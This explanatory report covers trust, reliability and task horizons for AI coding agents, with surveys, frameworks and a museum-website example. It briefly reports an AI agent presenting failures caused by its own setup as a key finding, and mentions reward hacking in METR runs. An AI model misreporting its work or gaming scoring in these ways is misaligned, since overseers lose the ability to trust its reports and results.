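# Trustworthy human-AI collaboration in software development: what it requires and how long it may take

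## How people and AI systems build software together

Software development is the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it and maintaining it. AI systems now share much of that work with people. A coding assistant is any AI tool that helps write, change, test or review software. Some assistants only suggest the next few lines while a developer types. Others, called coding agents, plan a task, edit files, run commands and react to the results over many steps. Software engineering researchers aim to make these assistants trustworthy, so that a developer would have good reason to rely on one as they would on a colleague.

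### One change, from request to maintenance

Suppose someone in a museum's press office asks the developers of its website which pages the public reads most. The request leaves out many details, so a developer turns it into a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Under this specification, the museum's server should offer a new address, or endpoint, that returns the ten web addresses that occur most often in the server's log, the file where it records every visit.

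The code is a short function that reads the log line by line, keeps a count for each address, sorts the counts and returns the top ten. The developer also writes tests, which are short programs that run the function on input with a known answer. Separate tests might use a twelve-line log, an empty log and a log with a damaged line.

On many teams, the developer then submits the change for review as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other developers can read, comment on, and accept or reject before it joins the project. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) explains that a pull request puts code, discussion, review and automatic checks in one place, and lets strangers contribute to an open project without direct control over it. Once a reviewer accepts the change, the team merges it and releases the new version to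 the server that the public uses.

Maintenance starts there and lasts as long as the program does. A year later, the server software's log format may change, causing the endpoint to return an empty list. Somebody then has to find the function, work out why its writer built it that way, and repair it.

### How a coding agent works

*AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same task, listing the ten most visited addresses in a log, to show how a coding agent works. The agent is built around a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions specified in the text and returns the results to the model.

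The process is a loop. The harness first collects the developer's instruction and some context, such as summaries of the project's files. The model then breaks the task into smaller goals and produces either code or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or reaches a stopping condition.

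In the worked example, the agent writes the function that reads the log, adds the endpoint, writes tests and runs them. One test fails because a line in the log lacks a field. The agent sends the error message back to the model, which writes a version of the function that checks its input first, and the agent runs the tests again. After they all pass, the agent writes the documentation. In a real project, it would often then open a pull request.

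In code completion, the older kind of assistance, the tool predicts a likely snippet from the code around the cursor, and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. The tool doesn't run the code, so it gets no feedback on whether the suggestion worked. The developer runs the code, reads the error messages and fixes the problems. An agent takes over that whole cycle, which allows much larger tasks, but the developer then sees the outcome of dozens of small choices at once. The agent also often writes the tests that determine when it stops, so if it has misread the task, the same mistake can appear in both the code and the tests.

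### How widely developers use these tools

Developers have adopted AI tools quickly. Stack Overflow, which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day.

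Coding agents in particular are now widely used. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026, in which 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most common tool, at 39%, up from 18% in January. GitHub Copilot was at 21% and OpenAI's Codex at 16%.

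For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked the same developers how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they attributed about 47% of it entirely to agents, 38% to themselves with some AI help and 27% to themselves alone. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) The split varied widely among developers. About 22% had agents write more than four fifths of their code, while 23% still wrote roughly three quarters of theirs by hand. Developers who work mainly in C and C++ wrote 38% by hand, well above the average.

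These are self-reports, and JetBrains sells its own coding agents. However, the company reweighted the answers so that its customers would not dominate them, and Stack Overflow's separate survey found results in the same direction. That direction is hardly in doubt, but a figure like 47% may not be accurate to the percentage point.

### Which parts they hand over

Developers became more willing to leave whole tasks to AI between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to JetBrains figures reported in a Japanese trade-press article, ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026). The share willing to let AI write application logic (the core of what a program does) rose from 18% to 50%. The share rose from 55% to 75% for writing tests and from 38% to 60% for refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). It rose less for code review, from 33% to 43%. The share not ready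 to leave debugging to AI fell from 76% to 54%, which is still a majority.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) gives a more detailed division of work. In August and September 2026, the researchers asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 activities, on a scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The table shows the results for nine of these activities, as percentages of those who answered.

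| Activity | Human | About equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86 | 8 | 6 |
| What a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83 | 9 | 8 |
| What counts as evidence that it works | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Understanding the domain or unfamiliar code | 49 | 32 | 19 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36 | 28 | 36 |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27 | 30 | 43 |
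| Implementing, and checking with tests | 15 | 19 | 66 |
| Mechanical refactoring and fixes | 8 | 14 | 78 |
| Throwaway prototypes | 4 | 12 | 84 |

Ververs and colleagues used a convenience sample, recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and well over half of the respondents worked in Germany. The order of the activities is more reliable than the numbers for each, because 69 people who did not use coding agents put the activities in much the same order, though they wanted a larger human part in nearly all of them.

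The researchers also compared these answers with what four well-known early adopters had written about their own practice in 2025. Those four chose which information mattered for a task and divided the work into reviewable pieces themselves, while the 2026 respondents shared both jobs with the agent. Views on accountability had not changed. Users and non-users agreed almost unanimously that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes.

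Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 9,428 pull requests that five coding agents made to 489 popular open-source Python projects, and found that they were mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks. The projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, compared with about 85% of those from people. The data end on 20 November 2025. Ververs and colleagues place a jump in the agents' reliability in that same month, so the data cover an earlier generation of tools.

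Delegating work to AI can add to the time developers spend on review. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on JetBrains' full survey of 28,945 developers, reports that more than half of the employed developers who use agents had used them for over 60% of the past month's tasks, but 58% of developers said they need to spend more time reviewing what AI produces. This fits the answers Stack Overflow collected about trust. The largest group, 48%, trusts AI output when they can easily verify it, while only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

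### From smart tool to smart workmate

Researchers want to move beyond this arrangement, in which people hand over work and then check it. *Trustworthy and Synergistic Artificial Intelligence for Software Engineering* (Lo, 2023) set out this goal when ChatGPT and Copilot were still new to most developers. Lo saw trust and synergy as the two main obstacles. Practitioners drop tools they do not trust, and novices may trust them too much. Synergy means that a person and a tool together achieve more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. An accurate tool can still fail at this if it interrupts at bad moments, or if it handles one narrow step without taking the larger job into account.

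Lo expected the "smart tool" to become a "smart workmate" once both obstacles were overcome. Unlike a tool, a workmate has "responsible autonomy", which people also expect of a human colleague. It works without close supervision, and others can be confident that it will do so responsibly. It could build part of a program as a peer, or plan and coordinate the work as a manager. It would belong to a mixed team in which agents deal with each other as well as with people, and it would adjust when members join or leave. Lo called this state Software Engineering 2.0 and thought it would also need new law on who is responsible when people and agents build something together. It would follow a stage of better tools that still need supervision. Lo did not estimate how many years either step would take.

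Agents already have much of the autonomy in this picture. They can carry a task through many steps, and many developers use them for most of their tasks. Responsibility is harder to judge from surveys. 86% of agent users want the human to make the final decision on shipping. This may be because agents are not yet good enough to make it. It may also be because employers, customers and courts want a person to answer for the result, which would still be true if agents were much better.

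### The goal as researchers put it in 2026

A larger group discussed the question at a workshop near San Francisco airport on 25 and 26 February 2026. The workshop was hosted by the Computing Community Consortium, a committee of the US Computing Research Association that brings researchers together to work out long-term aims for the field. Most of the 41 participants came from universities. Others came from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, and from government bodies including the US defence research agency DARPA. None of the listed participants came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The organisers asked how AI-powered development, and the organisations that depend on it, must change to produce not just code but systems that are affordable, secure, maintainable and verifiable.

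*Beyond Code*, the workshop's report (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), groups nine findings under three themes. The first is gaps in current tools and skills. What a user wants gets lost when ordinary language is turned into code. Experts gain a great deal from AI, while weaker developers grow dependent on it. Programming languages were designed for human readers and suit the models poorly. Code that works often falls short in security, speed or numerical accuracy.

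The second theme is the pace of change. Developers increasingly direct many agents and spend more effort on requirements. University researchers lack the computing power of the large companies and risk being limited to evaluating commercial products that have already been built. The third theme is the burden of managing the agents and their code. Agents overwrite each other's changes, and pieces that work separately may fail together. When no person wrote the code, the reasons behind its design are lost, so later maintainers have little to help them understand it. Code also arrives faster than people can review it.

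Burns and colleagues make nine recommendations, including models that ask users what they want, models that deliver code with a formal proof (a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification), and retraining for developers. They give no dates for any of the recommendations.

The findings are expert judgment from two days of discussion, and the report cites only three outside sources. Its account of current practice is also dated. Burns and colleagues describe AI use as mostly local code generation under human supervision, and the surveys they cite are from 2025. People still supervise AI in late 2026, but half of JetBrains' respondents would now leave application logic to it.

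### Verification and validation

As code becomes easy to produce, Burns and colleagues expect the difficulty to move to the start of a project, when people decide what they want. They describe this as a shift from verification to validation. In verification, people check a program against its specification ("Did we build the system right?"). In validation, they check whether the specification and the program are what people wanted ("Did we build the right system?").

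The museum's endpoint shows the difference. It counts every address correctly, handles damaged lines and passes all its tests, so by those tests verification has succeeded. But when the press office opens the list, the museum's logo is at the top, because every page on the site loads that image. Below it are pages that search engine crawlers fetch day and night. The office had asked what the public reads, but the specification covered only addresses in the log, so the program meets the specification and is of no use to the office. More tests against the same specification would also pass. Somebody in the press office has to look at the list to find the mistake, or the developer or the agent has to ask beforehand whether images and crawlers should count.

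## What makes a coding assistant trustworthy

The museum's developer had good reason to rely on the endpoint to count addresses correctly, but not to show what the public reads. Whether a coding assistant is trustworthy similarly depends on what someone relies on it for and whether they have good reason to. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what counts as good reason, and an assistant can be trustworthy by one account but not by another.

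### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Trust is a person's decision or readiness to rely on an assistant. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) notes that either can exist without the other. Developers may trust an assistant that does not deserve it, or avoid a trustworthy one because they cannot see what it is doing. Acceptance means only that a developer kept the suggested code or merged the pull request.

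*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, in the expectation that they will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Much later research uses this definition. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for doing any harm. This may look like trust, but the employee cooperates because they see little risk.

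Developers may merge code from an assistant they doubt because they expect tests and reviewers to catch any mistake. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) calls this "trust laundering", meaning that confidence in the checking process replaces confidence in the assistant.

Acceptance is easy to measure because the editor can record what a developer does with each suggestion. Baltes and colleagues wrote their critical review because some software engineering studies had used such records, or adoption of the tool in general, as a measure of trust. The work they criticise includes articles with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which have a commercial interest in adoption. Baltes and colleagues do not count how many studies equate trust with acceptance, but they did find that few papers define trust. Of 2,670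 papers from leading software engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one drew on an established model of trust. In information systems research, by contrast, 20 of the 24 papers they analysed built on such a model.

*Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap. It reviewed 18 papers on language models in software engineering, and only 5 defined trust, all using definitions from other fields.

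Baltes and colleagues object to measuring trust by how often developers accept suggestions, because trust is an attitude and acceptance is a behaviour with many other causes. A developer with a deadline in an hour may accept code they would otherwise question. Another may trust the assistant but reject a correct suggestion because they had a different design in mind. An acceptance rate also does not show whether the accepted code was good, so it cannot separate deserved trust from misplaced trust. Baltes and colleagues still think researchers can use the rate to compare two designs of the same tool, and that developers who see their own rate may form a better idea of what the tool can do.

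Survey results also suggest that many developers use AI tools without trusting them. IBM's *What is agentic engineering?* reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted their accuracy. Khati and colleagues define distrust as actively expecting failure or harm, which is more than a lack of trust, so many developers evidently use tools that they expect to fail some of the time.

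Baltes and colleagues also borrow a distinction from philosophy between well-grounded and justified trust. Trust is well-grounded, or calibrated, when it matches how trustworthy the other party is, and justified when it rests on good evidence. Someone who believes a skilfully forged performance report has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Trust can also be well-grounded by luck, when someone guesses right without good evidence.

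### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier authors had explained trustworthiness using one to ten characteristics. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a company may trust a good analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

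Mayer and colleagues' main example is a mentor. A mentor who has ability could help a junior colleague but may not. One who also has integrity might still use the junior's admitted mistakes in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who lacks ability may do real damage to the junior's career. A perceived lack of any one factor can therefore undermine trust. But they treat all three factors as matters of degree and leave open how low one can fall before trust fails.

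Khati and colleagues applied the three factors to coding models. Ability became accuracy, efficiency and reliability. Benevolence became alignment with the user's immediate goals, such as getting code that meets the need, and long-term goals, such as keeping up their own programming skills. Integrity became whether the company training the model works securely and ethically and keeps bias, outdated information and security flaws out of the training data. They also surveyed 25 people, two fifths of them students. Respondents chose accuracy most often for every task, and 60% had trouble telling trust from trustworthiness.

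Developers had described their trust in similar terms before coding agents existed. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022. The interviews were mostly about GitHub Copilot, which then only completed code. The developers judged its ability by the time it saved them. On integrity, they wanted to know about privacy and copyright. They often complained when they talked about goals. One had to "fight with Copilot" to get rid of unwanted suggestions, and another worried about losing their "programming muscles".

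Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to software. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties that people perceive as acting of their own will. Baltes and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether anyone can trust an AI system. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers the phrase "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, and some argue that a system without emotions or responsibility cannot be an object of trust. Others adapt the concept of trust to machines. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) reports that users tend to attribute intentions to AI tools and feel betrayed when the tools fail.

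A developer can judge an assistant's benevolence by whose interests its behaviour serves, without settling whether the assistant wants anything. If a company charged by the amount of text and trained its assistant to write needlessly long programs, the assistant would fail on benevolence.

### A broader list for agents

Aleti and colleagues consider the three factors a useful basis but too narrow for coding agents. Khati and colleagues had in mind models that generate or complete code. An agent also works with people and makes many decisions along the way, so developers need grounds for relying on those decisions as well as on the finished code.

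Their own list has four dimensions. Technical quality covers correct and consistent results, speed, security, robust behaviour on bad input, and cost. Transparency and accountability mean people can find out how and why the agent made a decision, trace the code back to a requirement, reproduce the result, and identify who is responsible for it. Epistemic humility means the agent communicates its uncertainty and the limits of what it knows. Societal and ethical alignment covers fairness, privacy, legal compliance, safety, sustainability, and the agent's fit with the team. The list is based on argument and earlier literature, and nobody has yet tested whether agents that score well on it serve developers better.

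Aleti and colleagues say that no single dimension is both necessary and sufficient, and they doubt that the lack of one always makes a system untrustworthy. In their view, a combination of dimensions that suits the setting justifies reliance. But they also write that an agent that frequently produces incorrect results cannot be trustworthy, which seems to make correctness necessary in every setting.

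The two lists overlap most closely on performance, which one calls ability and the other technical quality. In both, performance alone is not enough. Epistemic humility has no clear counterpart among the three older factors. The nearest is integrity, because Mayer and colleagues include in it whether someone's actions match their words.

The lists conflict because benevolence concerns the good of the person who trusts, while ethical alignment concerns the good of everyone the software affects. Mayer and colleagues discuss a manager who gives a favoured employee resources at other people's expense, which is benevolent towards the employee but shows little integrity. Similarly, a coding agent that copied customers' records into a test file because the developer wanted realistic data would serve the developer but violate the customers' privacy.

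They also disagree about transparency. Khati and colleagues treat it as a way for users to recognise a model's trustworthiness, whereas Aleti and colleagues treat it as part of trustworthiness. On Khati and colleagues' older account, an opaque assistant could be entirely trustworthy, but nobody would be able to know.

Researchers also disagree about whether trustworthiness depends on users' perceptions or is a property of the system itself. Mayer and colleagues describe what the trusting person perceives, and Wang and colleagues hold that a tool's trustworthiness depends on how users interpret what its interface shows them. Khati, Aleti and their colleagues treat it as a property of the system, regardless of what anyone perceives. A research goal needs this last meaning, because otherwise a company could reach the goal by making its assistant more persuasive.

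### A correct patch that nobody can explain

Suppose the museum's log format changes and an agent repairs the endpoint. The tests pass and the list is right. But the repair discards every line above a certain length, and nobody on the team can explain why that works.

The patch is fine on ability alone, but it falls short in transparency and accountability, which are on the list by Aleti and colleagues. Melo (2026) also argues, in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, that correctness alone does not make output trustworthy. Assistants often explain what their code does but not why it fits the project or which alternatives they passed over. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) observes that a polished change that passes its automatic checks no longer shows that any person understood it or will maintain it.

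However, people already depend on plenty of code they have never read. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, recall computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 point that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compilers and other tools that produced it. A formal proof could also show that a patch meets its specification even if nobody could follow the code. Ayon (2026), in *From Helpful to Trustworthy*, plans a system along these lines. One agent proposes code and another writes specifications in a form that a conventional program can check, which leaves the developer to confirm that the specification captures what they meant.

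An explanation is therefore one kind of evidence among several, and a team can manage without it if it has stronger evidence. The museum's team trusts the patch. That trust is well-grounded, because the patch works, but only weakly justified, because the team has only its tests. This may be enough for a script that someone runs once, but it is a poor basis for trusting an endpoint that somebody will have to maintain for years.

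### An assistant that never signals doubt

A coding assistant that marks the changes it is unsure of can let fewer errors into a program than a more accurate one that doesn't. Suppose two assistants each make 100 changes, and a reviewer has time to read 20 of each assistant's changes and spots every error in those. One assistant gets 95 changes right but presents all 100 with the same assurance. The reviewer picks 20 at random and finds, on average, one of the five errors, so four get into the program. The other assistant gets 90 right but marks 20 as doubtful, and those 20 include nine of its ten errors. The reviewer reads them and finds all nine, so one error gets in.

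A more accurate coding assistant has greater ability, but a less accurate one can deserve more reliance if it has the epistemic humility to indicate where it may be wrong, because reviewers can read only a little of the code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes the same need among reviewers of large AI-written changes, who want help seeing which parts deserve trust and which need careful reading.

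The advantage disappears if the warnings are poor. An assistant that marked its changes at random would not help the reviewer, and neither would one that marked all 100. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model's confidence scores misled people about the quality of its output. Experience can partly replace warnings when errors fall in predictable places. For example, one developer they interviewed had learned not to rely on Copilot for accessible web pages. If the reviewer has time to read everything, the more accurate assistant is better. Failing to flag doubts does the most harm when people can check only a fraction of the work, which is increasingly normal with agents.

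### Failures that have not surfaced yet

Suppose an agent has maintained a company's login code for a year without incident, and the team has stopped reading its changes. The code contains a flaw that no attacker has found. Under the definitions of Khati, Aleti and their colleagues, the team trusts an agent that is not trustworthy. The team cannot tell this agent from a sound one.

A short record of success is weak evidence that a tool is reliable, even when its failures are visible. One developer told Wang and colleagues that after seeing Copilot do something ten times, they were fairly sure it would do it an eleventh time. But a tool that fails one time in five, independently each time, still has about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. A record of success is even weaker evidence of security, because developers may not notice security flaws. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026)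 argues that developers usually have little evidence that assistants are competent at security or aligned with their interests there, yet their trust remains high.

Baltes and colleagues explain why such trust can persist in software. The harm from a bad change tends to come late and fall on someone else, such as a reviewer, a security team or a user. The developer who accepted the change may have left the company by then. If the employer rewards developers for closing tickets, each can reasonably feel little personal risk while the risk to the organisation grows.

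A clean record is good evidence only about failures that would have shown up in it. V and colleagues suggest lengthening the record by tracking whether later changes reverse or amend the patches an agent contributed. A team could also search for hidden flaws. If it searched properly and found nothing, its trust would be justified, though that trust might still be mistaken.

### A human standard or one set by the stakes

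Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Software Engineer* that AI software engineers need at least the level of trust that human engineering practice has established. They grant that people also write bugs and security holes. But a team that accepts a colleague's code can usually ask the colleague about it, has someone to blame, and knows the colleague's reputation. An AI system offers less of this, so they want technical evidence to make up for it. Tests that the agent generates along with the code give some initial trust. An explicit statement of what each function should do gives more justification for trust, and formal proofs give greater trust than testing alone.

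There are good reasons to require agents to perform better than people. Agents write far more code, so the same error rate per change would lead to more errors overall. Their errors may also be less independent than people's. Melo warns that agents built on the same model can share blind spots, so that an agent reviewing another's work misses the mistakes the other made. Human colleagues have blind spots too, but those of a popular model would affect thousands of projects at once.

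The difficulty with this standard is that people do not trust all human engineering equally. A team may let a new employee edit the documentation in the first week but touch the payment system only after a year. A human standard would also rule out harmless reliance on agents. Most of the agent users Ververs and colleagues surveyed would leave throwaway prototypes to the agent, and it would be odd to call them reckless because the agent falls short of a good engineer.

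Alternatively, a team can set the standard for each task according to its stakes. V and colleagues give the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits it without review, the main question is how bad a failure would be, since nobody will notice a subtle error until it causes trouble in use. The agent's consistency also matters more, because it will make the next decision alone too. The team should therefore demand different evidence for the same patch depending on whether a developer reviews it.

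*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly holds that trust should depend on the quality of the code, the risk of the change, the credibility of the evidence and who is accountable. Melo also recommends that developers accept low-risk, well-explained changes quickly and spend their time on uncertain or high-impact ones. The developers Wang and colleagues interviewed already worked this way in 2022. One, for example, relied on Copilot for a proof of concept but not in production.

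This standard has its own weaknesses. Someone has to judge the stakes, often before they are clear. A prototype may end up in production, and V and colleagues note that an assumption that was harmless in a design discussion becomes serious once other agents have written code on top of it. Developers may also be the wrong people to judge, because if they bear little of the harm from bad code, as Baltes and colleagues argue, they have a motive to call a task low-risk. The standard also doesn't define when the work of making assistants trustworthy is finished, because almost any assistant is trustworthy for something.

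The stakes of a task are still a better guide than the human standard for deciding whether to rely on an assistant, provided that the people who would be harmed have a say in judging those stakes. The human standard is most useful when an agent would replace both a competent engineer and the usual checks on that engineer's work.

The choice between the stakes standard and the human standard also affects any forecast of when assistants will become trustworthy. Assistants already meet the stakes standard for some work, and the range of that work will widen gradually. They will meet the human standard only when they match good engineering practice in all kinds of work, which will take longer. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore differ by years if they use different standards.

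### Five requirements

Whichever standard a team applies, the five properties below cover most of what affects whether a developer can rely on a piece of work. The list leaves out wider matters such as fairness, sustainability and cost, which affect whether a company should use an assistant at all. V and colleagues likewise set ethics and efficiency aside when judging whether one specific act of reliance is warranted.

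1. Reliability: the assistant produces acceptable results consistently, across tasks and repeated attempts. Ability and technical quality both depend on this. So does the value of checking, because a good result from one run means little if the next run goes differently.
2. Checkable results: a person or a program can establish whether the work meets its specification. The unexplained patch is acceptable only as far as this holds.
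3. Grasp of intent: the assistant builds what people want, including what they have not said. This is the part of benevolence that applies most readily to software, and it is what the museum's first endpoint lacked.
4. Honesty within granted authority: the assistant's reports match what it did and how certain the result is, and it takes only the actions that people have permitted. This combines epistemic humility with integrity, understood as a matter of conduct. Careful training does not guarantee that an agent will leave alone the files that nobody asked it to touch.
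5. Fitness for human oversight: people can follow the work, interrupt it and reverse it without having to read every line, for instance because the agent supplies the evidence they need to judge it. Otherwise a developer may become what Melo, borrowing a term from the researcher Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone": the person who takes the blame for a failure that they had no real chance to prevent.

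## Reliability: how often the assistant succeeds

An agent that repairs the museum's endpoint correctly today may fail at the same repair tomorrow. A language model picks each fragment of text partly at random from the likely ones, so two runs on the same request can take different steps and produce different results. One successful run therefore shows that the agent can do the task, but not that it will do so reliably.

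### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with similar names keep capability and reliability apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. A model that succeeds 80% of the time gets these values:

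| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 10.7% |

The same model scores almost perfectly on pass@k and poorly on pass^k. Pass@k is the right measure when it is easy to pick out a good attempt. For example, a team with thorough tests for a function can have an agent write it five times and keep a version that passes. Pass^k is the right measure when every attempt is used without such a check. If the museum has an agent install software updates every week without review, and a failed update takes the website down, the chance of ten weeks without such an outage is about 11%.

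The formulas assume that the model has the same chance on every task, which is rarely true. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. For that rate, the formulas give a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%, while METR's split gives 62.5% and 37.5%. Retrying therefore helps less than the formulas suggest, but repeated success is more common. A developer who learns which jobs the agent always gets right can rely on it for those, even if its average success rate is mediocre.

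Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a small test in which current models were similarly uneven. The technology publication VentureBeat planted five kinds of bug in its own survey software, which has about 8,400 lines of code, and gave four models three attempts at each. All four models fixed the simplest bug every time, and none fixed the hardest, in which two errors hid each other's effects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 10 of its 15 attempts. Seven of those passes must have been on the other three bugs, so it fixed four of the five bugs at least once, but only two or three of them every time. Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine attempts at about a third of the cost, and the one-attempt difference could easily be chance.

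### How errors compound

Each attempt is a series of steps. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a task, gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To finish four tasks in five, the agent would need to get 99.78% of its steps right.

An error rate that sounds excellent for one step is therefore too high for long tasks. But small improvements are valuable for the same reason. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

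Agents can recover from many of their mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.5%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, the chance is about 90%. Success on a long task therefore depends on how often the agent makes a mistake and leaves it in place. Programming suits agents well because compilers, tests and error messages expose many mistakes within seconds, so agents can repair them. In the earlier log example, the agent repaired its function because a test failed.

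Some mistakes produce no such signal, or a misleading one. In VentureBeat's test, for example, two bugs hid each other, and the visible symptom did not lead to the cause. An agent may also misread a request at the start and then take 90 more steps that are all consistent with the misreading. Nothing fails in such a run, and its steps are far from independent.

Even a clear signal helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. The model set the limit on text length too low for the systems it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those systems rather than a flaw in its own setup.

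An agent can also recognise a problem without doing much about it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an August 2026 experiment in which a Princeton-led team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had already obtained AI reviews that raised many of the same objections, but they responded by adding caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent. This behaviour is some reason to doubt that more time and money alone would have fixed the problem, although two papers are a small sample and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

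### METR's task horizon

An agent's steps are hard to count and hard to judge as right or wrong, so METR relates success to the length of the whole task. The task horizon, which METR calls the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR expects a model with a 50% horizon of two hours to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually needs much less time than that.

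METR first has people attempt the tasks. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then make six attempts at each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring, known as reward hacking. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

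success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the model's record of passes and failures. When the task length t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50% for any b. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. A typical long task might involve debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour problems in a row would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

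METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A developer who knows the code would be faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do what an experienced colleague does in a day.

### From half the time to nearly every time

Few teams would leave a job to an agent that fails at half of its attempts. The idea of compounding errors gives a rough way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at a higher success rate. Suppose the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of success is then one half on a task of length h, one quarter at 2h and one eighth at 3h, or in general

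success rate = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, the task length at which it succeeds with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, this gives about 5 hours at 80% success, 71 minutes at 95% and 14 minutes at 99%.

METR's own 80% figures provide a check. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes those for GPT-5 from METR's report, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

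| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by the formula | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 5 h | about 4 h |

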